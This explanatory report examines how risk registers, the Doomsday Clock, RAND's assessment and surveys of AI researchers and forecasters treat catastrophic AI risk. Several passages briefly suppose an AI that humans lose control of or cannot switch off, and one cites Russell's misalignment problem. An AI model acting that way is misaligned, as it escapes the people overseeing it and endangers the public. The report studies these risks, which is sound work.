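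One reasonable defence of the focus on military AI is that it suits the report's purpose of encouraging international cooperation and stronger global institutions, since military AI is plainly a matter for treaties between states. Garcia argues that most existing efforts to govern AI deal with civilian uses, which leaves military uses without common rules. With limited space, the foundation might do more good by addressing that gap than by adding another general survey, particularly once the International AI Safety Report had begun to provide one every year. Garcia also describes systems that armies already use, whereas the old chapter depended heavily on a machine that did not yet exist.

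The slower schedule is also defensible, because a new assessment every two years is more useful than a yearly one that repeats old material. The argument about AI hardly changed between the foundation's yearly editions, whereas the chapter it published in 2026 was written from scratch.

The omission in 2024 is much harder to justify. From 2020 to 2022 the foundation had told readers that the world's late response to climate change made it considerably worse, and that experts wanted action on AI for the same reason. It then left AI out of the first edition it wrote after the technology reached the general public. It said it preferred to focus on the most significant threats of today, a preference its earlier editions had warned against. This looks like an unusual kind of lag, because the editors removed a risk already on the foundation's list just as other institutions were adding it.

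The narrower scope in 2026 also has drawbacks. Under the ten per cent threshold, AI in decision support becomes a global catastrophe mainly if it helps to start a nuclear war, and the edition already has a chapter on nuclear weapons. Garcia's chapter leaves out dangers that don't arise through a war between states. A reader comparing the 2022 and 2026 editions might conclude that the foundation now considers AI less dangerous, when it may only have chosen a different topic. A sentence on what the chapter excludes would have prevented this misunderstanding.

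### How the Board sets the Clock

The Science and Security Board announces the Clock's setting each January. Its members, specialists in nuclear policy, climate, biology and technology, ask whether humanity is safer or at greater risk this year, compared with last year and with the whole period since 1947. They discuss the evidence until they agree on a time, without publishing scores or a formula. They then release a main statement with a longer section on each field, and AI is covered under "disruptive technologies".

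The Board began to count in seconds in January 2020, when it moved the hand from two minutes to 100 seconds.

| Statement | Seconds to midnight | The Board's main reasons | Technology in the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | 100 | Nuclear danger and climate change, made worse by information warfare | Deepfakes; autonomous weapons; a call to keep nuclear command in human hands |
| January 2021 | 100 | Poor handling of Covid-19, as a sign of how governments would meet larger dangers | Mostly false information online |
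| January 2022 | 100 | Continuing nuclear, climate and biological dangers | Mostly false information online |
| January 2023 | 90 | Largely the war in Ukraine | Mostly disinformation |
| January 2024 | 90 | War in Ukraine, nuclear rearmament and record heat | Generative AI as a major development; disinformation; autonomous weapons |
| January 2025 | 89 | Too little progress on any of the main dangers | AI in military targeting; how far machines might take part in nuclear decisions |
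| January 2026 | 85 | Aggression and nationalism among the major powers, and failing cooperation | Language models; new pathogens; nuclear command; disinformation |

The Board raised concerns about AI in weapons and nuclear command in January 2020, before ChatGPT's release and when the foundation's AI chapter was still mainly about superintelligence. The Board's military focus is unsurprising in an organisation that atomic scientists founded after the Second World War. In later years, the Board returned to the subject with more examples, as armies used AI to choose targets in Ukraine and the Middle East.

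### January 2023

On 24 January 2023, 55 days after ChatGPT's release, the Board moved the Doomsday Clock to 90 seconds to midnight, at the time the closest it had ever been. The Board attributed the move largely, though not exclusively, to the war in Ukraine and the risk that Russia would use nuclear weapons. It did not cite large language models as a reason.

The Board normally deliberates in the autumn, so it had probably formed its judgement before most members had used ChatGPT. Two months of public use had also not yet produced the kind of harm the Clock is meant to represent. It would have been rash for a board that weighs nuclear war and climate change to move the hand because of a chatbot.

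The Board gave AI more attention a year later, in January 2024, when it called the advance of generative AI one of the most significant technological developments of the past year. It reported, without taking a side, that some respected experts feared AI threatened humanity's existence while others thought this fear distracted from immediate harms. It expected AI to magnify disinformation and was particularly concerned about weapons that choose their own targets.

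### What 85 seconds cannot show

The Doomsday Clock did not move in 2024, the year in which AI gained the most space in the accompanying text. Between January 2020 and January 2026, the Clock moved fifteen seconds in total. Ten of those seconds came in 2023, in a single step that the Board blamed mainly on a war and in which generative AI had no role. AI may have contributed to the other five, but nobody outside the Board can tell how much.

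Suppose, for example, that the Board did think in separate amounts, and that in one year it judged that nuclear danger had added six seconds' worth of risk and AI three, while better climate policy had taken away five. The hand would move four seconds, just as it would if AI had added four and nothing else had changed. The Clock would show 85 seconds to midnight in both cases, although AI is a secondary concern in the first and the only cause of the movement in the second. A year without movement is just as ambiguous, because a growing danger from AI could cancel out an improvement elsewhere.

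The Board probably could not divide the Doomsday Clock's seconds among separate threats even if it wanted to, because the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists treats AI in 2026 largely as something that makes other dangers worse. AI-made falsehoods obstruct efforts to deal with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some researchers fear that AI will help to design new pathogens, which is equally a biological threat. The head of US Strategic Command has said that a human will always make the final decision on nuclear weapons but that AI might be part of the systems that advise on it. The Board replies that heavy dependence on software nobody can inspect would still be dangerous. That danger could be counted as nuclear or technological.

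The written section is a better guide, although its length does not measure weight either. In 2026, six of its nine paragraphs concern AI or false information, and the others deal with cuts to American science, conflict in space and missile defence. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists begins with the growing sophistication of language models and their tendency to produce invented facts. It notes a public debate about their risks but does not say which side it finds convincing. It criticises the US government for revoking an order on AI safety, and reports that American officials and industry lobbyists are pressing the European Union to weaken its AI Act.

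Neither the section nor Garcia's chapter, published six weeks earlier, discusses humans losing control of AI systems in general. Both treat AI that advises people who command nuclear weapons as the gravest danger. The two institutions came to AI from nuclear weapons and international cooperation, so they would naturally notice that danger first. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between groups with different starting points, but they do identify a plausible route from present-day software to a catastrophe. The surveys seldom do that, since a respondent who rates AI's severity at 6 out of 7 doesn't have to explain how the harm would happen.

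## Government risk and threat assessments in the United Kingdom and the United States

Every edition of the UK Government's National Risk Register since 2020 has discussed AI, but none has scored it, because the register scores only sudden events and officials class AI as a slow pressure. In July 2025 the government published a separate analysis of slow pressures, which discusses AI at some length but gives no probabilities. In the United States, a 2022 law led to an assessment that covered AI alongside nuclear war and pandemics. The law doesn't require another for a decade.

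### How British officials score a scenario

Unlike survey respondents, British officials have to describe how a harm would happen before they score it. The National Risk Register is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. A government department is responsible for each risk, and it writes a reasonable worst-case scenario and estimates its likelihood and impact. For accidents and natural hazards, the department uses data and modelling. For attacks, it assesses the attackers' intentions and abilities and the vulnerability of their targets, then converts the result into a percentage likelihood.

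In a typical scenario added to the 2026 edition of the UK's National Risk Register, attackers break into one or more shared data centres and steal customers' data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. The centres take days or weeks to recover, and restoring the information could take years. Officials put the chance of this happening within two years at between 5 and 25 per cent, and rated the impact as moderate, or 3 out of 5. That rating means 41 to 200 deaths, or costs of hundreds of millions of pounds.

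Both scales are coarse. Each likelihood band covers percentages about five times higher than those in the band below, so a risk can become much more likely without its score changing. If AI tools raised the chance of the data centre attack from 6 to 24 per cent, its likelihood score would still be 4.

The impact scale also stops at level 5, "catastrophic", which covers anything above 1,000 deaths. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, a submission to Parliament, Sam Hilton counted a risk that could kill thousands of people as extreme, which is roughly where the government's scale stops. An event that killed 2,000 people in Britain would get the same impact score as one that killed all 69 million. If each had a 0.1 per cent chance of happening, both would occupy the same square of the grid, although the expected number of deaths would be 2 for the first and 69,000 for the second. This may not matter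 much to emergency planners, since either event would overwhelm the services they run, but it means the grid doesn't show how the government ranks an existential risk against a flood.

### AI in the editions of 2020, 2023 and 2025

| Edition | Published | Assessment behind the scores | Risks | Where AI appears | Score for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2020 | Completed in 2019 | 38 categories on the grid | A passage on long-term trends | None |
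| 2023 | August 2023 | Completed in autumn 2022 | 89 | The foreword and a passage on chronic risks | None |
| 2025 | 16 January 2025 | Rolling reassessment | 89 | A paragraph and a list of chronic risks | None |
| 2026 | 14 July 2026 | Rolling reassessment | 95 | A chronic risk that affects other entries | None |

HM Government's *National Risk Register* (2020) mentions AI together with quantum technologies in a few sentences about long-term trends. Both were expected to change how the economy functions and how people work. The register says that much of this change might be beneficial and advises readers to stay aware of it. It also states that none of these trends had been assessed for likelihood or impact.

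HM Government's *National Risk Register* (2023) gave AI more space. Oliver Dowden, then Deputy Prime Minister, wrote in the foreword that technologies such as AI were transforming the world and brought risks. A longer passage named two possible harms, more false information and a loss of economic competitiveness if the country handled AI badly. Most of the rest described the government's response, including its plan to host the first global summit on AI safety.

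The text about AI was therefore up to date in August 2023, but the scores around it came from an assessment officials had finished in autumn 2022, at about the time of ChatGPT's release. The news coverage did not make this distinction. The BBC's *Future pandemic and extreme weather among key threats to UK* reported that the list included risks from advances in AI, which appeared in the document but not in its grid.

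HM Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) came out seventeen months later. It repeated the general paragraph about AI from 2023 almost word for word, including its two examples of harm, but dropped the longer passage. It also listed the eleven main changes since the last edition, including new scores for African swine fever and for disruption to oil trade routes, and revised scenarios for cyberattacks on hospitals and transport. None of the eleven was about AI, although the government had just begun to reassess risks whenever the evidence changed.

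### Acute and chronic risks

AI is absent from the grid because the government began separating acute risks from chronic ones in the 2023 edition. An acute risk is a distinct event, such as a wildfire or a terrorist attack, that may need an emergency response. A chronic risk is a continuous challenge that gradually erodes the economy, people's way of life or national security. Governments usually deal with chronic risks by changing policy, since there is no single moment that calls for an emergency response.

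The 2020 edition scored chronic risks on its grid, including serious and organised crime and antimicrobial resistance, in which drugs stop working against infections. Both disappeared from the grid in 2023. Officials had reviewed their methods over the previous two years and had already left chronic risks out of the assessment they finished in autumn 2022. The change took effect just as far more people began to worry about AI, but officials are very unlikely to have made it to keep chatbots off the register.

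AI fits the chronic category in some respects, because its effects on employment, public trust and competition between companies build up over years without a clear point at which they become an emergency. But in both 2023 and 2025 HM Government described the implications of AI as "spanning chronic and acute risks". A biological attack by a group that used an AI system to help make the weapon, for example, would be an acute event.

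The treatment of false information suggests that a risk can move between the grid and the chronic risks in either direction. In 2020, "undermining the democratic process" was on the grid, and the register summarized the risk from disinformation. By 2025 officials listed disinformation as a chronic risk, and the grid had no entry about democracy. The 2026 edition has one again, covering attacks on election infrastructure, leaks of hacked documents, intimidation of candidates and a worsening online information space. Officials had found events they could describe, and they could presumably do the same for AI.

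### The Chronic Risks Analysis of 2025

When the 2025 register came out in January, the UK Government's new assessment of chronic risks was still classified, and readers could see only a list of 26 headings. The government published the analysis on 8 July 2025, describing it as its first assessment designed for medium- and long-term risks.

The UK Government says that scoring likelihood and impact works less well for chronic risks, which are systemic and lasting. For each one, officials instead summarised the evidence, ran workshops on possible futures and mapped how it might affect other risks. The resulting analysis describes each risk and gives examples of what the government is doing about it. It doesn't score probability or severity, so readers can't tell whether officials consider AI a greater risk than others on the list, such as plant pests.

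The four pages on AI concentrate on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. They cover many harms:

- unfair decisions that result from biased training data
- malicious data that someone inserts into a training set to skew the results
- fraud, false information and sexual images of children
- cyberattacks by people who previously lacked the skill
- job losses, which would also reduce income tax receipts

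Officials expected that easier access to AI, particularly to open-source models, would help less sophisticated criminals in the short term. For the longer term, they were unsure how many jobs AI would displace and thought an arms race between countries might make it harder to agree on rules. A diagram links AI to seven other risks. In one link, criminals use frontier AI to design biological weapons, which would be an acute risk and does appear on the grid.

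These pages don't discuss people losing control of AI systems. Nor had the register, and in February 2026 the government was asked in Parliament whether the next edition would. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied in writing that the government already treated AI as a chronic risk. Loss-of-control scenarios belong in a separate register of AI risks at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government therefore tracks the danger, but not in the document that emergency planners use, and the public can't compare it with other risks.

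Some of the evidence was also old by the time of publication. Of the fourteen footnotes in the AI section, seven cite works from 2023. The four that cite works from 2025 all refer to the government's own strategies, plans or announcements. The claim that the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months comes from a 2023 review. The section does not cover reasoning models, which had been available for ten months by July 2025.

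### What follows from having no place on the grid

AI has no score on the grid, so the grid would not show it if officials became much more worried about AI between 2023 and 2026. A reader who compared the editions might conclude that nothing had changed. The surveys have the opposite problem, because AI can move up a ranking when its label or the panel changes, even if concern about it has not grown.

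Each scored entry comes with a scenario and a description of what responders would need to cope with it. According to the London Borough of Hillingdon's *Multi Agency Community Risk Register*, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires bodies such as councils and the emergency services to assess the risk of emergencies from time to time. They use the national documents to do this. Staffordshire Resilience Forum's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), for example, sorts local risks into the same five likelihood bands and five levels of impact. A local planner can look up a flood or a power cut on such a grid and build an exercise around it, but has no equivalent scenario to rehearse for AI.

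AI affects planning indirectly, through its effect on other entries. The UK Government now requires the departments responsible for acute risks to show how chronic ones, including AI, make them worse. Its guide to the 2026 register gives the example of cyberattacks, which AI can automate and allow less skilled people to carry out. Defence Online (2026) reports that the government added seven risks to that edition, including cyberattacks on data centres, water companies and police systems, and removed one, the loss of Russian gas. Darren Jones, the minister who presented the changes, said that AI offered criminals new ways to attack. None of the seven new entries is about AI itself, but AI is part of the reason for several of them.

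Officials plan for consequences that many dangers share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services, instead of trying to list every danger. Hospitals, for example, need generators whether a storm, a foreign army or an AI system cuts off the power. This is a good argument against a separate entry for AI, which on this view would add a cause to the list without changing the preparations.

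The argument works best when a new danger resembles an old one, as Covid-19 showed. Before Covid-19, officials based their pandemic scenario on influenza, assuming that a plan for influenza would largely work for other respiratory diseases. They have since replaced it with a more general scenario. Pat McFadden, the minister responsible for the 2025 register, wrote that the inquiries into Covid-19 and the Grenfell Tower fire had shown that the country was less prepared than it should have been. An AI system that nobody could switch off might cause familiar kinds of damage, but responders would also have to find and stop the system, which generators and field hospitals would not help them do.

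### The United States

The best-known American series, the Annual Threat Assessment, is mainly about what foreign states and armed groups might do to the United States, so AI tends to appear in it as something a rival has or wants. In the 2025 edition, for example, the intelligence agencies judged that China had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. The danger that an American company might cause harm by accident doesn't fit easily into the series.

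Congress required a broader assessment in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law on 23 December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill. ChatGPT had been released just over three weeks earlier, too late to influence the drafting. The Act directed the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess the risks of human extinction and of events that could seriously set back civilisation worldwide. It listed severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden changes to the climate, and threats from the development and use of emerging technologies, but did not mention AI by name.

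The law called for expert estimates of the overall risk over the next 30 years and, where feasible and credible, separate estimates of each threat's likelihood and consequences. The government commissioned the work from RAND, an American research organisation. Henry Willis and colleagues published *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in October 2024, about ten months after the legal deadline. They interpreted "emerging technologies" mainly as AI and gave it its own chapter, alongside the five natural and human-made hazards that Congress had named.

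The RAND researchers reviewed the research on each hazard, described how likely it was and what harm it could do, and considered how the risk might change over the next decade. They also judged the quality of the evidence, which varies widely between hazards. Astronomers can count asteroids and geologists can date past eruptions, but nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate.

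RAND's 2024 *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* concluded that the risks from asteroids and supervolcanoes were staying about the same, while those that depend on human activity, including AI, were likely to grow. It treated AI chiefly as something that could make other catastrophes more likely, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. It also treated the gradual loss of people's power over their own institutions as a serious possibility. Its conclusions about AI were much less certain than those about natural hazards, and it gave no probability for an AI catastrophe.

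Omitting a percentage is defensible, because the law asked for credible estimates and an invented one would not have been credible. But without one, a government can't tell from the assessment whether to spend more on AI than on pandemics. Like the British analysis of chronic risks, the assessment describes the danger without comparing it with others.

The Act requires a new assessment every ten years. That interval suits supervolcanoes, but it is very slow for AI, which changes quickly. OpenAI was founded less than nine years before RAND published its report. If the government waits until about 2033 for the next assessment, officials will by then be relying on a nine-year-old judgement.

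### Are official registers too slow?

Governments have reasons to move more slowly than survey organisers. The UK's 2022 assessment drew on 25,000 pieces of data and hundreds of experts inside and outside government. Officials rate their confidence in each score, and panels of specialists challenge the results. A survey respondent can change their mind about AI after reading one alarming article, but a department that wants to change a score needs evidence that would convince these specialists.

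Secrecy also slows publication, because much of the underlying material is classified and officials have to decide what they can publish without helping an attacker. In the register, they group the most sensitive scenarios together and print only an average score. This process probably explains part of the gap of nearly six months between the release of the list of chronic risks and the release of the full analysis.

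Stability also has some value for the people who use these documents. Hospitals, water companies and local forums use the register to write plans, train staff and buy equipment, which they couldn't do sensibly if the scenarios changed every month. The American law likewise requires officials to act on the assessment by adding a strategy for catastrophes to federal emergency plans and testing it in an exercise. A newspaper ranking creates no such duties, so its publisher can work quickly and accept occasional errors.

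These are good reasons to take care over each judgement, but not to leave long gaps between judgements. The British government accepted this when it moved its risk register to rolling reassessment. Officials published updates in January 2025 and July 2026, and the second added lessons from the 2025 power cuts in Spain and Portugal. The complaint that the register is late is now much weaker for acute risks.

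The complaint is still fair for AI, and classifying AI as a chronic risk makes the problem worse. The government reassesses acute risks, such as African swine fever, as often as the evidence requires, but it has promised a new analysis of chronic risks only "before the end of this Parliament". That could mean 2029, so the section on AI may go unchanged for four years. Chronic risks are assumed to change slowly, and AI is the clearest exception on the list. In his foreword to the 2025 analysis, McFadden wrote that each of the risks was evolving "every hour, every day".

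Without abandoning their standards, officials could keep AI's gradual effects in the chronic analysis and write one or two acute scenarios for the register, as they did for interference in elections. The likelihood scores would be very uncertain, but officials have already published an entry with wide uncertainty, on a nationwide digital outage. Infosecurity Magazine reports that they put its likelihood anywhere from 1 per cent to more than 25 per cent, and its impact anywhere from moderate to catastrophic.

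## Surveys of AI researchers and forecasters

In surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median AI researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI would eventually lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The 2023 survey took place in the first autumn after ChatGPT's release, and its respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task thirteen years sooner than the 2022 respondents had. Researchers therefore took the danger seriously well before the World Economic Forum gave AI its own entry, but ChatGPT seems to have changed their view of how soon AI would matter far more than their view of how dangerous it was.

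### How AI Impacts surveys researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led every survey in the series. Her team writes individually to authors who have recently published at leading AI venues. Before 2023, it recruited only from the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. The 2023 invitation described the survey's subject as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, and the team paid participants.

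Grace, Stewart and colleagues released the 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* in January 2024, three months after the fieldwork. The journal version, published by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues under the same title in October 2025, covers both the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | 2016 | 12 June to 3 August | 5 to 24 October |
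| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Venues | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every task better | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every job better | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median chance of an extremely good long-run outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
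| Share wanting more priority for AI safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

AI Impacts uses the term "high-level machine intelligence" for the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent estimates when that will be feasible by giving three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fits a smooth curve to each person's pairs, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50 per cent.

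These dates depend heavily on how the question is framed. In 2023, respondents who were given years and asked for probabilities put the 50 per cent point 34 years away, while those given probabilities and asked for years put it 17 years away. Respondents also expected machines to take about 70 years longer to master every job than every task, although a job is little more than a set of tasks. These inconsistencies make the 2047 estimate too unreliable to plan around.

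The change between surveys is more reliable than the dates because the team asked the same questions in the same ways in 2022 and 2023, so most of the distortion should cancel out. Even the 34-year figure was shorter than the 37 years from the combined 2022 answers.

Respondents changed their nearer forecasts much less. They gave high-level machine intelligence a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2027, compared with 2029 previously. For 32 specific tasks, from folding laundry to fine-tuning a language model, they moved the expected date one year earlier on average, though they moved it later for 11 of them. Distant dates shift more easily because a modest rise in everyone's probabilities can bring the 50 per cent point forward by many years.

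AI researchers sharply revised their forecast date for high-level machine intelligence only in October 2023. That was the same autumn in which the World Economic Forum's panel first ranked AI 6th over ten years, and probably some months after AXA's experts had moved it to 4th. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers had brought the date forward by only one year, and the 2022 respondents expected AI to manage most individual tasks later than the 2016 respondents had.

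Researchers' views on the need for caution, though, had shifted years earlier. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose by 19 points between 2016 and 2022, but by only 2 over the next year, which included ChatGPT's release. The median chance they gave to an extremely good outcome halved between 2016 and 2022. They also came to attach more importance to a problem described by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an advanced AI gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Most of the 2023 respondents called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, but they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems.

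### Four questions about catastrophe

Grace's team asks every respondent to assume that somebody eventually builds high-level machine intelligence, and to divide 100 per cent among five possible long-run outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also receives one of three more direct questions, assigned at random, about the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

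| Wording | Answers in 2022 and 2023 | Median in 2022 and 2023 | Mean in 2023 | Gave 10% or more in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run outcome is extremely bad | 559; 2,704 | 5%; 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 149; 1,321 | 5%; 5% | 16% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 162; 661 | 10%; 10% | 19% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | Not asked; 655 | –; 5% | 14% | 41% |

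The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents give very large numbers. If five people answer 0, 1, 5, 10 and 64 per cent, the median is 5 and the mean is 16. The 64 accounts for most of the mean, but the median would be the same if that person had answered 10.

The answers aren't fully consistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could destroy or disempower humanity, so it can't be more probable than all the ways combined. Yet in both years the median was 10 per cent for loss of control and 5 per cent for an AI catastrophe from any cause. Respondents probably found a catastrophe easier to imagine once the question supplied a cause. Both figures are therefore better read as rough estimates.

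The median can stay at 5 per cent even when many answers change, because most people answer a question like this with a round number. This happened with the long-run question. The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance fell from 48 per cent in 2022 to 38 per cent in 2023, and the mean fell from 14 to 9 per cent. The smaller survey had more than 500 answers, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the ten-point fall in the share.

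Researchers may have become slightly less pessimistic after using the new systems. But 27 per cent of respondents did not finish the questionnaire in 2022, compared with 5 per cent in 2023. If those who gave up in 2022 were mostly unworried, that year's figure was too high. The wider choice of venues is less likely to explain the change, because in 2023 researchers from the two original conferences had very similar opinions to the other respondents.

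Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected powerful AI thirteen years sooner but did not think it more dangerous, partly because respondents to the long-run question assume that the technology will exist at some point and predict only how things turn out. A change in the expected date gives them no reason to change their answer if they think the danger lies in what such a machine would be like, but it does if they think society needs time to prepare. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave this need for time as their reason for expecting faster progress to be riskier. Few of the researchers in 2023 seem to have reasoned that way.

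In a separate question in 2023, respondents rated how much concern eleven harms deserved over the next thirty years. Eighty-six per cent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 79 per cent for the manipulation of public opinion and 73 per cent each for dangerous groups making powerful tools and for authoritarian control of populations. In the same weeks, the Forum's respondents put misinformation first on their two-year list. The organisers admit that the ratings do not separate how likely respondents thought a harm was from how disastrous they thought it would be, and the Forum's severity question has the same flaw.

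### Whether the questions and the respondents skew the result

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the best-known objection. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to participate in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. He thought many of them were written from the point of view of people who already believed that AI threatened humanity's existence. For some questions, respondents had to assume that somebody would build high-level machine intelligence, which not every researcher accepts. He thought critics could use almost any answer to such questions to support alarm.

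Dietterich is right about the long-run question. But the three direct questions don't ask respondents to assume anything about high-level machine intelligence, so a researcher who thinks nobody will ever build it can answer 0. Those questions produced medians of 5 and 10 per cent, no lower than the long-run question. Grace adds in her *FAQ* (2025), a reply to critics, that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as inequality, before the questionnaire mentioned extinction.

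His broader complaint is harder to answer. Asking people for the probability of human extinction suggests that it is a sensible thing to estimate. Everyone who finished the survey saw at least two such questions, so comparing different versions of the question can't show the effect of asking it at all.

Other critics suspect that worried researchers were more willing to take part. Only 15 per cent of the people the team contacted in 2023 responded, so the views of the other 85 per cent could matter a great deal. Grace has several replies:

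- The invitation didn't mention risk, and about 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have left in protest at the content.
- Only 10.3 per cent of respondents said the social effects of smarter-than-human machines were a particular interest of theirs.
- Respondents who had thought about those effects little or hardly at all gave the same 5 per cent median as everyone else.
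- People who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond, and they gave higher probabilities than average, so their absence would have lowered the result.

The median among respondents who had barely considered the subject is the most persuasive of these results, because they can't have taken part to publicise a fear they didn't have. It is weaker evidence of how well anyone had thought through their answer.

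Grace also mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that something like 10 per cent of non-respondents might have stayed away because of their opinions. She doubts the figure and says it would have little effect anyway. A rough calculation supports her on the effect. Her team wrote to about 20,000 people, and roughly 17,200 didn't respond. If 1,720 of those refused because they thought the subject was nonsense, and the rest resembled the respondents, the share putting the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or more would fall from 58 per cent to about 53 per cent. The median would still be 5 per cent.

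The result is more fragile if the other non-respondents also differed. If only 48 per cent of all 17,200 would have answered 5 per cent or more, the median for the whole group would be just under 5 per cent. That would still not support the old reassurance that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction, which Grace mainly wants to refute.

Critics have also pointed to the funding, which came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both of which support work on risks from AI. Grace answers that such funding is easy to find, and that the team uses much of it to pay respondents so that people without strong opinions will take part. That seems a fair reply, and the team has published its questions and anonymised data for others to check.

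### What researchers name without prompting

A team at University College London avoided Dietterich's problem by not mentioning any danger in its question. It asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries "What worries you most about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. About 3 per cent named existential risk. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team concludes that they are not.

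That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The question shows what comes to mind first, and people can think a risk quite possible without naming it first. Researchers could give catastrophe a 10 per cent chance and still write "misinformation" on the form because they see misinformation every day. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey were also more likely to express serious concern about false information than about a powerful AI with the wrong goals.

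The London result counts against a different claim, that fear of extinction dominates the field. Grace also says that AI researchers commonly express more concern about other issues. She thinks her own method is stronger, since the London team had a response rate of 4 per cent and excluded about a fifth of the completed questionnaires. She is not a neutral judge of her own work, but with so low a response rate, the respondents could easily differ from the field.

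In the London survey, about four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29 per cent were in favour, according to Tech Brew (2025). The London researchers complained that most views in the field were "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people", including the leaders of AI companies.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting exercise from June to October 2022, ending shortly before ChatGPT's release. Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and their colleagues recruited specialists in several dangers, along with superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams, where they explained their reasoning, tried to persuade one another and could revise their forecasts. One question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction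 by 2100.

| Group | Participants | Median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 88 | 0.38% | 0.10 to 0.75% |
| AI experts | 59, together with the nuclear and biological experts | 3% | 0.49 to 10% |
| Nuclear and biological experts | Included above | 2% | 1.00 to 4.03% |
| General experts on existential risk | 15 | 4.75% | 1.9 to 14% |

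Grace and colleagues report that the AI experts' median, 3 per cent, was about eight times the superforecasters'. The experts' interval is wide because there were few of them, and its lower end overlaps with the superforecasters' range. The experts' median is close to the 5 per cent that AI Impacts' much larger group gave in the same summer, although the AI Impacts question also covered disempowerment.

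Neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, even though the organisers had given people incentives to make their best case. The groups probably disagreed over something that arguments don't easily settle, such as how far to trust a plausible chain of reasoning about an event that has never happened. If one side had lacked some piece of information, sharing it should have narrowed the gap.

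The superforecasters' record is a weak reason to prefer their estimates, because it comes from questions that resolved within months or a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting events in 2100. They start from how often similar things have happened, which works well for elections and wars but gives little guidance about a technology without precedent. The experts' estimates have a different weakness, since people who already fear a danger are more likely to make a career of studying it. This may apply most strongly to the general experts on existential risk, who gave the highest median.

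### Percentages and odds

The same research team also asked college graduates for their probability of extinction from AI, to test how much the answer depends on its format. Some gave a percentage. Others first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The two groups' typical answers differed by a factor of nearly one million.

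That difference is far larger than the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. It suggests that many people have no settled estimate in mind and form one based on how the question is presented. They tend to give whole numbers between 0 and 100 when they see a blank box with a percentage sign, and tiny fractions when they see a list of freak accidents.

The test changed both the examples and the format, so it can't show which change had the effect. It also doesn't show which answer was better. The lightning example may have led people to give far lower figures than they would on reflection, just as the percentage box may have led them to give higher ones.

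Grace doubts that her respondents were similarly confused. She argues that someone who meant 0.0001 per cent but felt obliged to type a whole number would more likely type 0 or 1 than 5. It would also be strange if the many respondents who gave 10 per cent or far more had all meant a minuscule chance. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had presumably encountered other rare events, gave numbers similar to or slightly higher than those of other respondents. She adds that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once.

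These are good arguments against the idea that respondents who write "5 per cent" mean one in a million. They are weaker against the milder worry that people write "5 per cent" as a conventional way of saying "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". That habit would also help explain why the median was 5 per cent in all three surveys. AI Impacts already assigns question wordings at random, so it could easily test this by giving some respondents the "1 in X" format.

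### The panels of 2025 and 2026

In late 2025, a team led by Michael Noetel and Alexander Saeri of the University of Queensland ran a Delphi study, in which experts rate risks anonymously, read one another's reasons and then rate the risks again. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports the results from 272 experts, who rated 24 AI risks over three rounds. For each risk, they assigned probabilities to five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophic, included outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy.

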